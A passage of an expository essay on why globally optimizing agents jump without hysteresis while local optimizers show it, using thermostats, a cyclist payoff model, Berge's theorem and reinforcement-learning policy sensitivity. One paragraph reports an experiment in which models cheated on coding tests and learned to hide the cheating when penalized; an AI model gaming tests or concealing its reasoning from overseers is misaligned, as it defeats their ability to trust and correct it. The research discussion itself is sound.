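# Why globally optimal agents jump without hysteresis and locally optimizing agents show both

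## Abrupt changes, reversible changes and what hysteresis means

A system shows hysteresis when its behaviour depends on its history as well as its present circumstances. A piece of iron that has been in a strong magnetic field stays magnetic after the field is removed, so two pieces of iron in the same conditions can behave differently if only one was previously in such a field. Hysteresis also occurs in circuits, living cells, the climate and international trade. Agents can show it too, where an agent is anything that selects among possible courses of behaviour, from an animal to a computer program.

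An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly while its circumstances change smoothly. Sometimes the behaviour reverts as soon as the circumstances return to where they started. If it reverts only later, or never, the agent shows hysteresis.

### A thermostat with two thresholds

Dennis Bernstein explained hysteresis using a household thermostat in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007). Set to 70 °F, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the house cools to 68 and off when the house warms to 72. At 70, the furnace is on if the house has been warming from below 68 and off if the house has been cooling from above 72.

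This device illustrates most of the vocabulary. The control parameter, written θ, is something outside the agent that varies smoothly, here the temperature of the house. (In a real house the furnace also affects the temperature, but here we assume an experimenter sets it.) A jump is a finite change in behaviour at a point where θ changes only infinitesimally, as when the furnace goes from no heat to full heat while the temperature slowly passes 68. The state is anything carried over from the past that affects the present choice, here the position of the switch. Hysteresis means that behaviour at a given θ depends on how θ got there, so undoing the cause does not immediately undo the effect. For example, if the house starts at 69 with the furnace off, cools to 67 and then warms back to 69, the furnace is on at the same temperature where it was originally off.

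A simpler thermostat, with a single threshold at 70, can be described as an agent with a payoff, the number it tries to make as large as possible, which depends on its choice and the circumstances. Let heating have the payoff 70 − θ and not heating the payoff θ − 70. The argmax is the choice, or set of choices, with the highest payoff at a given θ: heating below 70, not heating above 70, and both at exactly 70, where they tie. A thermostat that recalculated the argmax at every moment would jump at 70 in either direction, and at 69 its furnace would always be on. It is a memoryless agent, one whose choice depends only on the present θ. As Morris points out in *What is Hysteresis?*, noise alone can make a switch of this kind flip back and forth around its set-point, which would wear out the furnace. Engineers separate the two thresholds on purpose to prevent this, so hysteresis in a thermostat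 is not a defect.

The last term needs choices that can be close together or far apart, which a furnace with two settings does not offer. The switch in an old-fashioned thermostat does, because it is a pivoted glass bulb of fluid that can tilt through a range of angles. If the angle is the choice and the payoff rises as the bulb's energy falls, then each of the bulb's two resting positions is a local optimum, meaning a choice that beats all nearby choices, though a distant one may be better. A light tap does not move the bulb from one resting position to the other, because every small tilt away from rest lowers the payoff. An object that keeps no records can therefore still depend on its past through its present position, which is the state.

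### The sweep test and its four outcomes

The simplest way to look for hysteresis is a sweep test, which raises θ and then lowers it, lets the behaviour settle at each step, and compares what the agent does at the same θ in both directions. IUPAC's chemistry definition, *hysteresis* (2025), describes a value that depends on the direction of change and proposes measuring hysteresis as the difference between the upward and downward runs.

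In *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, Kikuchi (2024) tested simulated gene networks for hysteresis by raising an input signal from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005, then lowering it the same way. At every step, Kikuchi ran the network to a steady state without resetting it. If the outputs on the way up and on the way down never differed by more than a millionth, Kikuchi classed the network as having a single stable response. Larger differences in the middle of the range marked a network with a hysteresis loop.

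In the same test on the two-threshold thermostat, from 65 up to 75 and back, the furnace's state differs between the upward and downward legs at every temperature between 68 and 72. A sweep from 69 to 71 and back is too narrow to reveal this. It crosses neither threshold, so the furnace never switches and the thermostat appears to have no hysteresis.

A sweep can show a jump or no jump, and its two legs can match or differ. All four combinations occur.

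| | Same behaviour on both legs | Different behaviour on the two legs |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth change** | A pendulum under a slowly varying push | A bar of magnetic material in a varying field |
| **Abrupt change** | Water that boils and condenses at one temperature | A thermostat with two thresholds |

Water is a clear example of a jump without hysteresis. Its density changes enormously at the boiling point, but boiling and condensation ordinarily happen at the same temperature and pressure, as Christopher Zeeman observed in *Catastrophe Theory* (1976). With care, an experimenter can heat liquid water well past its boiling point or cool vapour below the point where it should condense. The two transitions then happen at different temperatures, producing a hysteresis loop. So even for a single substance, we can't infer from the jump alone whether there is hysteresis.

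The bar of magnetic material is the reverse case. It shows hysteresis without a visible jump, so someone who checked only for sudden changes would miss it. In the model that Morris describes, the bar consists of many tiny magnets, each of which flips abruptly and has its own pair of thresholds. Because the thresholds differ from magnet to magnet, the total magnetization changes smoothly, along one curve as the field rises and another as it falls.

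Climate scientists have had to distinguish abruptness from irreversibility for practical reasons. The UK government's *global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 5* covers the effects of warming past 1.5 °C and then cooling back to it. It lists the loss of Arctic winter sea ice as potentially abrupt but reversible within years to decades, and the loss of the Greenland ice sheet as not abrupt but irreversible for millennia. "Abrupt" has a slightly different meaning there. The *Annex VII Glossary* (2021) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines it relative to the typical speed of past changes in the system, whereas a jump is sudden relative to θ, but abruptness and irreversibility are separate properties in either sense.

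### Delay, irreversibility and randomness

A response that only lags behind its cause also traces a loop, but the loop closes as the cause changes more slowly. When a weight on a spring is pushed back and forth against a fluid damper, the plot of its position against the force is generally an ellipse, which narrows as the pushing slows and collapses to a line in the limit. IEEE Control Systems Magazine contrasts this with a book slid back and forth across a desk, where friction keeps the loop open however slowly the hand moves. Only the book shows hysteresis. The name can cause confusion because it comes from the Greek for lagging behind. But James Alfred Ewing, the physicist who introduced it, wrote in 1885 that the lag he had found in stretched wires was "sensibly unaffected by the speed at which the load is changed".

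The slow limit therefore serves as a test. *Hysteresis and Stability* (Chow, Morris and Rabbah, 2020) applied it to the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + θ, where x is the behaviour. This equation has two stable resting values of x when θ is between about −0.385 and 0.385, and only one outside that range. As θ was made to oscillate more slowly, the loop remained and its vertical edges approached −0.385 and 0.385. A pendulum, which has only one stable resting position, showed no persistent loop in the same test.

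The UK government annex uses the term more loosely, counting a slow recovery caused by inertia as "a form of hysteresis". The strict sense is more useful because the two conditions need different remedies. Delay requires only waiting, while hysteresis requires moving θ past its old value, just as the house must warm beyond 70 before the furnace goes off. Morris notes that a magnetic material can approach a single curve if the field changes slowly enough, since heat can flip the tiny magnets with no change in the field. "Slowly" therefore has to mean slowly enough for the system to settle, but not so slowly that random fluctuations switch its state.

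Permanent irreversibility is a stronger condition than hysteresis because it means that no value of θ brings the old behaviour back, just as no temperature turns ash into wood. A thermostat has hysteresis, but its furnace always returns to its earlier setting if the temperature moves far enough the other way. In some of the networks that Kikuchi simulated, the one-way switches, the output was still high when the signal was back at zero. Comparing the start and end of a sweep reveals such cases, but it doesn't show what would have happened beyond the range the sweep covered.

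An irreversible change is often a hysteresis loop in which the control parameter can't reach the point where the system would switch back. Morris works through a genetic switch in bacteria that a chemical turns on at a concentration of about 40 micromolar. In the equations, the switch turns off again only at a negative concentration, which is physically impossible. The experimenters turned it off by raising the temperature instead. Similarly, according to the review *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks*, strengthening the feedback in a cellular switch can make it stay on when the stimulus has fallen to zero. Whether a change is irreversible therefore always depends on the control parameter and the range over which someone can move it. The climate literature also blurs the distinction between irreversibility and hysteresis. One definition that the UK government annex adopts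 counts a change as irreversible if undoing it takes a much larger push than causing it did, which describes an ordinary hysteresis loop.

An agent that acts randomly can appear to show hysteresis even if it has no memory. Suppose an agent flips a coin at every θ between 68 and 72. In a single sweep up and back down, its behaviour at 70 will differ between the two legs about half the time. Repeating the sweep separates the two cases, because chance differences have no consistent direction. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026), a study of hysteresis in artificial agents, paired upward and downward runs that shared the same random seed and computed a signed area for each pair, positive when the downward branch lay above the upward one. An average area clearly different from zero is evidence of a loop. Coin-flipping would give areas scattered around zero, but so could a crossed loop, whose two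 halves cancel.

### Where the question comes from

In his 1972 book *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, the French mathematician René Thom gave a general mathematical form to the idea that smooth causes can have sudden effects. Physicists already knew this from explosions and breaking waves, and Thom set out to show it in biology and the softer sciences. Ian Stewart (1997) recalls in *Speaking Volumes* that scientists often assume a sudden effect must have a sudden cause. Zeeman named the work catastrophe theory and became its main promoter. Its central theorem is that if a process minimizes or maximizes some function and is controlled by at most four factors, every sudden change in it must resemble one of seven basic shapes. Zeeman illustrated the theory with a cardboard disc on rubber bands, and with a dog torn between rage and fear. An angry dog that grows more frightened keeps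 attacking until it suddenly flees, while a frightened dog that grows angrier keeps cowering until it suddenly attacks. The two reversals happen at different mixtures of the emotions, so we can predict what the dog will do if we know its recent moods as well as its present one, but not from its present mood alone. By the end of the 1970s critics had attacked many of the applications to biology and society as speculative, and the dog is better as an illustration than as a finding. The mathematics survived, including the link between optimizing a function and changing abruptly.

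### The thesis

If an AI system's behavior changes abruptly, the people responsible for it want to know whether restoring the earlier conditions will restore the earlier behavior. *Layered Mutability* (2026) tested language-model agents with stored memory and found that restoring an agent's earlier instructions did not restore its earlier answers. However, almost any change to the text a language model receives can alter its answers considerably.

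An agent without memory cannot show hysteresis. If its choice depends only on the present θ, each θ has one choice attached to it, so the two legs of a sweep must agree. If the agent chooses partly at random, each θ has one set of probabilities attached to it, and the legs must agree on average. Optimizing globally from scratch is one way of having no memory, so an agent that does this can jump but must jump back at the same point. An agent that only improves on its present choice can also show hysteresis, because its next choice depends on the present one. Hysteresis therefore isn't a measure of how well an agent optimizes. A thermostat with a single threshold wrongly set at 60 is a poor optimizer, yet it has no hysteresis. A firm that has paid a large, unrecoverable sum to enter a market may be entirely right to show hysteresis by staying after the conditions that drew it in have gone.

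Memory makes hysteresis possible but does not guarantee it. The weight on the damped spring carries its position and speed from moment to moment, yet its loop still disappears when the pushing is slow. Some measurements on AI systems are ambiguous for the same reason. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a numerical mood that carried over between steps, and compared the mood's decline with its recovery. The area between the two curves was zero without carry-over, as the design guaranteed, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with the strongest inertia. These figures fit the thesis, since the loop appeared only when something carried over. But a mood that only catches up slowly with events would produce a similar gap through delay alone, and a slower run would be needed to distinguish that delay from hysteresis.

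## Why the best choice can jump, and why it jumps back

Two very different choices can be almost equally good. A tiny change in θ can then reverse which one is better, and an agent that always takes the better one switches abruptly. When θ returns, the ranking reverses again at the same point, so the agent switches back there.

### A payoff with two peaks

Imagine a cyclist riding laps of a road with a pothole in the middle. On each lap the cyclist chooses x, the distance to the right of the pothole at which to pass it, with negative values meaning the left. Riding through the pothole is bad, and so is swerving far off the road. The control parameter θ measures how much better the surface is on the right than on the left. A simple payoff with this shape is

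U(x, θ) = −x⁴/4 + x²/2 + θx.

At θ = 0 the payoff is 0 in the pothole, rises to equal peaks of 1/4 at x = −1 and x = +1, and falls beyond them. The term θx tilts this curve. For any positive x, the difference U(x, θ) − U(−x, θ) equals 2θx, so for any positive θ, however small, every position on the right has a higher payoff than its mirror image on the left, and the best choice must be on the right. When θ is negative, it must be on the left. The argmax therefore jumps from −1 to +1 as θ rises through zero, and from +1 back to −1 as θ falls through zero.

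| θ | Best choice | Best payoff | Payoff at the other peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −1.047 | 0.352 | 0.153 |
| −0.01 | −1.005 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| 0.10 | 1.047 | 0.352 | 0.153 |

The other peak is still a local optimum at these values of θ, so a cyclist who compared only nearby lines could stay on it. Because the slope of this payoff is x − x³ + θ, that cyclist would follow the equation that Chow, Morris and Rabbah studied and would switch sides near θ = ±0.385 instead of at θ = 0.

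### Why the best payoff does not jump

V(θ) denotes the best attainable payoff at θ. If a small change in θ alters the payoff of every choice by at most ε, then V also changes by at most ε, because the old best choice has lost no more than ε and no other choice has gained more than ε. So V changes continuously even where the best choice jumps. In the table, V falls from 0.260 to 0.250 and rises back to 0.260 while the cyclist changes sides.

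Claude Berge proved the general result, the maximum theorem, in 1959. It requires a payoff that is continuous in the choice and θ together, and a closed and bounded set of available choices that is either fixed or varies continuously with θ. (Limiting the cyclist to positions between −2 and 2 satisfies the condition on the set without excluding any choice that could be best when θ is small.) Under these conditions, V is continuous and the set of best choices is upper hemicontinuous. This means that if θ approaches θ₀ and the best choices along the way approach x₀, then x₀ is one of the best choices at θ₀. The proof is that each best choice along the way is at least as good as any given rival at the same θ, and because payoffs vary continuously, the inequality still holds in the limit.

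Upper hemicontinuity allows the set of best choices to shrink suddenly as θ moves away from θ₀. The set contains both −1 and +1 at θ = 0, but only a point close to +1 at θ = 0.001. Upper hemicontinuity rules out a best choice at θ = 0.001 that is far from every best choice at θ = 0. A unique best choice therefore moves continuously, and a jump can occur only at a tie. At a tie, an agent neither gains nor loses by jumping, so its performance score can look unremarkable while its behaviour changes completely.

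### The slope of the best payoff and the direction of the jump

The jump produces a corner in V at zero. By the envelope theorem, the slope of V at a given θ equals the rate at which the payoff changes with θ when the choice stays fixed at its best value. In the example this rate is x, so the slope of V equals the best choice, which jumps from −1 to +1 as θ passes zero.

To see why, take the choice that is best at θ₀ and plot its payoff against θ without changing the choice. This curve touches V at θ₀ and never rises above it, so the two curves have the same slope there, provided both have one. This argument doesn't require choices to lie near each other or form a smooth range. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds for any set of choices wherever V has a slope, while the standard versions had needed convex sets. Sinander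 (2022), in *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, also put no structure on the choices and proved that the formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, which requires that small departures from the best choice bring no first-order gain. The formula therefore applies to an agent choosing among chess moves or sentences as well as to one choosing a distance.

It also provides a check on loop areas calculated from sweeps. With a payoff like the cyclist's, the change in V over the outward leg equals the area under the graph of the best choice. The return leg subtracts the same area, so the loop area is zero. If a real sweep gives an area clearly different from zero, the agent was not at the best choice throughout.

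The jump at zero is upward when θ rises, and this too is general. Suppose x is best at θ, and x′ is best at a larger value θ′. Then x′ has no advantage over x at θ and no disadvantage at θ′, so its advantage cannot be smaller at θ′ than at θ. In the example, the advantage changes by (θ′ − θ)(x′ − x), so x′ cannot be smaller than x. Donald Topkis extended this result to any payoff in which raising θ increases the gain from moving to a larger choice. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes how such results lead to threshold rules in inventory control and queueing, which divide the possible circumstances into regions with one best action in each.

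Without this property, the best choice can reverse direction during a single upward sweep. A commuter might drive in severe cold, walk in mild weather and drive again in severe heat. The downward sweep has the same two jumps at the same temperatures, so there is still no hysteresis.

### Why the jump reverses

A memoryless agent cannot show hysteresis. An agent that finds the argmax afresh at each θ is memoryless wherever the best choice is unique, because that choice then depends only on θ. This is true however complicated the payoff is and however many jumps the sweep contains.

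The argument assumes that the payoff depends only on the present choice and the present θ, that the available options don't depend on what the agent did before, and that the agent compares all of them each time. If changing sides meant riding over a kerb, the cyclist's payoff would depend on the side chosen on the previous lap, and even a perfect optimizer could show hysteresis. The argument also assumes that θ includes everything relevant that changed. If it rained between the upward and downward legs, the cyclist might take a different line at the same θ because of the rain, and an experimenter who overlooked it would mistake the difference for hysteresis.

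Behaviour can still depend on history when two choices tie. At θ = 0 the cyclist has two best choices, and someone who breaks ties by habit will ride on the left if θ has risen to 0 and on the right if it has fallen to 0. Any change in θ, however small, removes this dependence. An experimenter who took readings at exactly θ = 0, once while raising θ and once while lowering it, would see one mismatched pair, and could avoid it by shifting the readings slightly.

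Ties are isolated here because the payoffs of the two peaks change at different rates as θ varies. Other payoffs can tie over a whole range of θ. Suppose a grader prefers format A when θ is below 0, prefers format B when θ is above 1, and gives both the same mark in between. An agent that keeps its last format whenever the marks are equal will switch to B as θ rises past 1 and back to A as θ falls below 0. This agent shows a full hysteresis loop even though it never makes a suboptimal choice. However, it is not memoryless, because its choice at a tie depends on its last format.

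### When new options appear

An agent's behaviour can also jump because it becomes able to do more, even if the payoffs of its existing options don't change. With θ fixed at 0.1, let c be the furthest right that the cyclist has the skill to ride. As c rises from −0.9, the best available line stays on the left at −0.946, with a payoff of 0.153. Once c is positive, the cyclist can ride slightly to the right of the pothole, but staying on the left still has a higher payoff. When c reaches about 0.486, riding at that limit has the same payoff as staying on the left, and the best choice jumps across. It then moves right with c until it reaches the peak at 1.047. If the cyclist's skill declines again, the best choice jumps back at the same value of c, 0.486.

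In this case the range of options grows continuously, so Berge's conditions hold and the best payoff does not jump. A new option that arrives all at once breaks those conditions. If someone removed a barrier that had completely closed off the right side, the best payoff would jump from 0.153 to 0.352 along with the choice. Giving a software agent a new tool can have the same effect. Taking the tool away restores the old behaviour, provided the agent keeps nothing from the time it had the tool.

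### The Policy Cliff

Many AI systems learn through reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) used Berge's theorem to analyse how the best behaviour depends on that reward. Here the whole reward function takes the place of θ. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The payoff is the total reward over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

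The value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. If the reward changes by at most δ in every situation, the optimal values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), because a change of δ at each step adds up to at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). When γ is 0.99, values can change by up to 100 times as much as the reward. They still change continuously, so by Berge's theorem the set of best actions is upper hemicontinuous. Xu proves that the optimal policy is continuous at a reward function if every situation has a single best action under it and all nearby reward functions.

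The optimal policy is discontinuous in the reward when actions tie for best. Xu proves this by raising the value of one tied action by ε and working backwards to a reward function that produces the altered values. That function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), so an arbitrarily small change in reward can make that action the only best one. An agent that had been taking another of the tied actions must switch. An agent that had been choosing among m tied actions with equal probability must move (m − 1)/m of its probability to the new best action, which is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten.

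How much this matters depends on how common ties are. Xu argues that they are common in language, where many continuations are equally acceptable, and especially when the reward depends only on the final answer, so that every successful route has the same value. A small formatting bonus or length penalty can then determine which of the equally correct answers is best.

Xu's bound and a theorem from Pokou together limit how far the instability extends beyond exact ties. Pokou defines the action gap as the difference in value between the best action and the runner-up, and proves that errors of at most ε in the values can change the best action only where this gap is at most 2ε. A reward change of δ can therefore change the optimal action only where the gap is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the best action is guaranteed to stay optimal if its lead exceeds 200δ.

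Xu also experimented on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. The training used three classes of prompts, covering safety, human values and general tasks, each with its own reward model. Two training runs differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, but the resulting models performed very differently on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data. A third run kept the first run's reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This also changed performance greatly.

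These results show that training can be sensitive to details, but they are weak evidence for a jump. Xu does not give the size of the reward modification, and two reward settings can't distinguish a discontinuity from a steep but continuous response. Xu also reports no repeat runs, so some of the differences may be chance, since reinforcement learning results commonly vary from run to run, as Xu mentions. One of the published cases that Xu reinterprets is an OpenAI experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding tests. When researchers penalized reasoning that revealed the cheating, the models solved more tasks honestly but also learned to hide the cheating that remained. Xu acknowledges that the size of this reward change is also unknown, whereas the theorem is about arbitrarily small changes.

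The theory is also limited because it describes optimal policies, and training may not find them. Training starts from existing weights and improves them in small, noisy steps, and Xu leaves the combined effect of this process and the reward to future work. Xu also didn't test a reversal, for instance by training the second model further with the original safety reward to see whether the first model's behaviour returned. Xu's mathematics treats the policy as a function of the reward, with a fixed rule for choosing among tied policies, so restoring the reward restores the policy by definition. If training instead tends to keep whichever tied policy it already has, it will behave like the agent with a habitual format, and a reward with many ties would give it many opportunities to do so.

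### Softened choice

An agent need not commit itself entirely to the best option. Suppose the cyclist considers only x = −1 and x = +1, whose payoffs differ by 2θ, and goes right with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−2θ/T)).

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. At T = 0.1, moving θ from −0.1 to +0.1 raises P from 0.12 to 0.88. The change is steep but continuous, and P passes through the same values on the way back, so there is no hysteresis. As T approaches zero, the curve approaches the jump of the pure argmax. On any single lap the cyclist still rides on one side or the other, so an experimenter would need many laps at each θ to see the smooth curve.

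This is the two-option case of softmax, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(payoff/T). In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls softmax the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from two main requirements: better options must be more likely, and the ratio of two options' probabilities must depend only on the difference between their payoffs. With three or more options, the ratios have to multiply as the payoff differences add, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products.

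Softmax also exactly maximizes a different payoff, the expected payoff plus T times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For the cyclist, this payoff is 1/4 + θ(2P − 1) + T·H(P), where H is the entropy. It has a single peak in P for every θ, even though the original payoff has two. Distant values of P therefore never tie, and the maximum moves smoothly as θ changes. Because the maximum is a function of θ, the reversibility argument applies as before.

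Xu proves the corresponding result for sequences of choices. Entropy regularization, which adds this kind of entropy term to the reward at every step, makes the optimal policy continuous. If the reward changes by at most δ, the probability of any set of actions in a given situation changes by at most δ/(2T(1 − γ)). The cyclist makes one choice at a time, so we can set γ to 0. Moving θ from −0.1 to +0.1 changes each of the two payoffs by 0.2, so at T = 0.1 the bound is 1, and the actual change in P is 0.76. But a continuous policy can still change sharply. With γ = 0.99 and the same temperature, the bound allows a complete change of behaviour after a reward change of only 0.002.

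Softening also lowers the payoff. At θ = 0.1 and T = 0.1, the cyclist takes the worse side on 12% of laps, losing 0.2 each time. Adding options can lower the average payoff further, whereas an agent that picks the argmax never loses by having more options. If the cyclist can also ride straight through the pothole, the average payoff falls from 0.326 to 0.318, because softmax gives even bad options some probability. Pitis observes that softmax is also hard to justify when some options are similar. If the right side offers two equally good lines instead of one, the chance of going right at θ = 0 rises from a half to two thirds, and the θ at which both sides are equally likely moves from 0 to about −0.035. Adding options can therefore shift an agent's threshold without changing any payoffs.

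### Flickering and dead bands

An agent rarely knows θ exactly. Suppose the cyclist judges the road surface again each lap, with random errors whose standard deviation is 0.05, and takes the side that looks better. When the true θ is 0.2, the errors almost never change the choice. When it is 0.02, the cyclist takes the wrong side on about a third of laps, and at zero the cyclist changes sides every second lap on average. Such rapid switching near a threshold, while the true circumstances hardly change, is called flickering.

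Pokou's theorem shows where flickering can happen. Misjudging θ by η changes the estimated payoff of each side by η, so it can alter the choice only if the gap between the payoffs, 2|θ|, is at most 2η, which means that θ is within η of zero. The mistakes therefore lose little payoff, because the two sides are nearly equal wherever the cyclist confuses them. Flickering is a problem mainly when switching itself does harm, such as wear on a furnace.

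Near the threshold, an agent that randomizes its choice with softmax keeps switching even if θ is constant and the agent knows it perfectly. Softmax does respond less sharply to each misjudgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies that always take the single best action can become brittle when the agent's estimate of its situation is noisy, and that a random policy can keep its variability under control.

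The usual engineering remedy is a dead band, as in the two-threshold thermostat. Within this range of θ, the agent keeps doing what it was doing. If the cyclist moves to the right only when θ appears above 0.15, and back to the left only when it appears below −0.15, then at a true θ of zero the chance of switching on any lap falls from one in two to about one in 740. The agent needs to remember only which side it used last time, and this turns a memoryless agent into one with hysteresis. An agent that treated any two payoffs within 0.3 of each other as tied, and broke ties by habit, would behave the same way.

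An alternative is to average several judgements of θ. The average of 25 independent judgements has a fifth of the error of a single one, which narrows the region of flickering. Averaging also uses memory, but it produces only delay, not hysteresis.

A wider dead band makes behaviour steadier but keeps the agent on the worse choice for longer. With perfect information about θ, the cyclist would stay on the left until θ reached 0.15, when the payoff would be 0.10 on the left and 0.40 on the right. The payoff would therefore jump by 0.30 when the cyclist switched, whereas it would not jump for a cyclist who always took the better side.

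## How a local optimizer gets stuck, and what noise and time change

The cyclist in the previous section compared every line across the road on every lap. If the cyclist instead tries only lines slightly to the left and right of the last one, and shifts a little towards whichever is better, this is local optimization, or hill climbing. It takes far less searching, but each choice depends on the one before.

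### Climbing from the last position

The payoff is still U(x, θ) = −x⁴/4 + x²/2 + θx, and its slope in x is x − x³ + θ. If the cyclist drifts uphill at a speed equal to this slope, then

dx/dt = x − x³ + θ.

The unit of time is arbitrary. For a cyclist who shifts by a hundredth of the slope on each lap, one unit is 100 laps. The drift stops where the slope is zero, which is where x³ − x = θ. When θ is close to zero, this equation has three solutions. The outer two are the peaks, and the middle one is the bottom of the dip between them. The cyclist can't settle in the dip, because after the slightest shift to either side, the cyclist keeps drifting uphill.

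The cyclist starts on the left at θ = −0.4, and θ rises slowly. The left peak moves towards the pothole and the bottom of the dip moves left, until they merge where the derivative of x³ − x, which is 3x² − 1, equals zero. This gives x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, and θ = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. A value of θ at which a local optimum disappears is called a fold. Just beyond this fold, the payoff rises all the way to the right peak, so the cyclist crosses to x = 2/√3, or about 1.155. When θ falls again, the cyclist crosses back at θ = −0.385, from x = 0.577 to x = −1.155. The loop is therefore 0.77 wide, whereas a cyclist who compared both sides would switch at θ = 0 in both directions.

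| θ | Left peak | Payoff at left peak | Right peak | Payoff at right peak | Loss from staying left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.946 | 0.153 | 1.047 | 0.352 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | 0.061 | 1.088 | 0.459 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | −0.022 | 1.125 | 0.570 | 0.59 |
| 0.385 | −0.577 | −0.083 | 1.155 | 0.667 | 0.75 |

When θ is between 0 and 0.385, the left peak is metastable, meaning that it is not the best choice but an agent there stays for a long time. Without randomness, the cyclist stays there until the fold, however slowly θ rises. The loss averages 0.38 over this range.

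The best attainable payoff never jumps, but the climber's payoff jumps by 0.75 at each fold. The two jumps add up to 1.5, the area of the loop in a plot of x against θ. They equal this area because the envelope formula from the previous section also holds at a local peak, so the payoff there changes at the rate x as θ moves. Over a full cycle, these smooth changes add up to minus the area of the loop, and the jumps must offset them because the payoff ends where it began. An observer can therefore detect a jump away from a local optimum from an agent's score, but not a switch at a tie.

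The crossing can be slow. Just past the fold, the slope near x = −0.577 is still almost zero, so the cyclist takes about 2.4/√d units of time to get through, where d is how far θ is past the fold. At d = 0.001 that is 75 units. An experimenter who waits only 20 units at each θ will record the jump too late and therefore measure too wide a loop.

### A climber that starts afresh

Suppose the same cyclist instead returns to x = −1 whenever θ changes and climbs again from there. Climbing from −1 leads to the left peak when θ is below 0.385 and to the right peak when it is above, so the cyclist jumps at 0.385 whether θ is rising or falling. Between 0 and 0.385 this cyclist always ends up on the worse side and loses as much as the one in the table. Yet there is no hysteresis, because the final position depends only on θ. Hysteresis requires the agent to search locally and to start each search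 where the last one ended.

Other fixed starting points move the jump without creating a loop. At x = 0 the slope is θ, so a cyclist who always starts there climbs right whenever θ is positive and switches sides at θ = 0, as a global optimizer would. The two match only because the payoff is symmetric. A cyclist who starts each climb at a random point between −2 and 2 ends on the right 36% of the time just above θ = −0.385 and 64% of the time just below θ = 0.385, and these probabilities are the same whether θ is rising or falling. Keeping the best of ten random starts makes the search nearly global. At θ = 0.1, it misses the better side about once in 1,700 tries.

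A jump or a lasting loop also requires a second peak. With the payoff −x²/2 + θx, the only peak is at x = θ and moves smoothly, so the climber never jumps. When θ rises at a steady rate r, the climber stays r below the peak, and when θ falls at the same rate, it stays r above. This gap of 2r between the two paths comes only from delay and disappears as the sweep slows.

### Zeeman's machine and the cusp

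Zeeman's cardboard disc gets stuck the same way the cyclist does. The disc turns on a pin through its centre, and two rubber bands pull on one point near its edge. The far end of one band is pinned to a board, and the experimenter moves the far end of the other. The disc turns until the energy in the bands is lower than at any nearby angle. The disc's angle corresponds to the agent's choice, and low energy corresponds to high payoff.

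As the experimenter moves the free end across a certain region of the board, a second energy minimum forms and becomes deeper than the first. The disc stays at the first minimum because a hump separates the two, and it swings round only when the hump disappears. If the experimenter then retraces the path, the disc does not move at this point, but swings back where the second minimum first formed. Zeeman attributes this to friction, which lets the disc come to rest at an energy minimum, where it stays unless something adds energy.

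The free end can move in two directions on the board, so the machine has two control parameters. A second parameter for the cyclist is μ, the severity of the pothole:

U(x, θ) = −x⁴/4 + μx²/2 + θx.

So far μ has been 1. For other positive values, a peak merges with the dip where 3x² = μ, which puts the folds at θ = ±0.385 μ^(3/2). *Metastability in simple climate models* (Berglund and Gentz, 2001) gives the same boundary as 27θ² = 4μ³. Repairing half of the pothole, so that μ = 0.5, narrows the loop from 0.77 to 0.27. At μ = 0.25 the width is 0.10, and at μ = 0 it is zero. On a map of θ against μ, the two lines of folds meet in a sharp point at θ = μ = 0, called the cusp. For negative μ there is only one peak at every θ, so there is no jump and no lasting loop.

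Changing the second parameter, μ, can free a stuck agent. Suppose θ is 0.1 and the cyclist is on the left, where the payoff is lower. If workers gradually fill in the pothole, the left peak disappears when μ falls to about 0.41, and the cyclist moves to the right. The cyclist then stays there even if the pothole returns to its old depth, so a temporary change in μ has changed the behaviour permanently while θ stayed fixed. If the workers fill the pothole completely before θ changes sign and let it reopen afterwards, the cyclist can move from one side to the other without jumping. Zeeman points out that a liquid can likewise become a gas without boiling if its temperature and pressure follow a path around the critical point.

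The cusp also turns small early differences into large, lasting ones, an effect Zeeman calls divergence. Two cyclists on a smooth road, one with θ = 0.001 and the other with θ = −0.001, ride nearly the same line. As the pothole opens, the first follows the peak that moves right and the second follows the peak that moves left. Each then stays on that side as long as θ remains between the folds.

### Random nudges and escape times

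So far the cyclist has climbed without error. Let small random nudges push the cyclist sideways as well:

dx = (x − x³ + θ)dt + √(2T) dW.

Here dW represents independent random nudges with a variance of one per unit of time, and T sets their strength. The cyclist usually climbs back after a nudge, but occasionally several in a row carry the cyclist through the dip. Given unlimited time at a fixed θ, the cyclist spends time at each position in proportion to exp(U/T), which is the softmax rule from the previous section applied to every position across the road. These proportions depend only on θ, so the cyclist's starting side would eventually stop affecting where the cyclist is.

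How long this takes depends on the depth of the dip. *Kramers' law*, a 2011 review that goes by the formula's own name, covers the mean time that a randomly jostled particle takes to pass from one resting place to another. For the cyclist, the formula gives

τ ≈ (2π/√(ab)) · exp(B/T),

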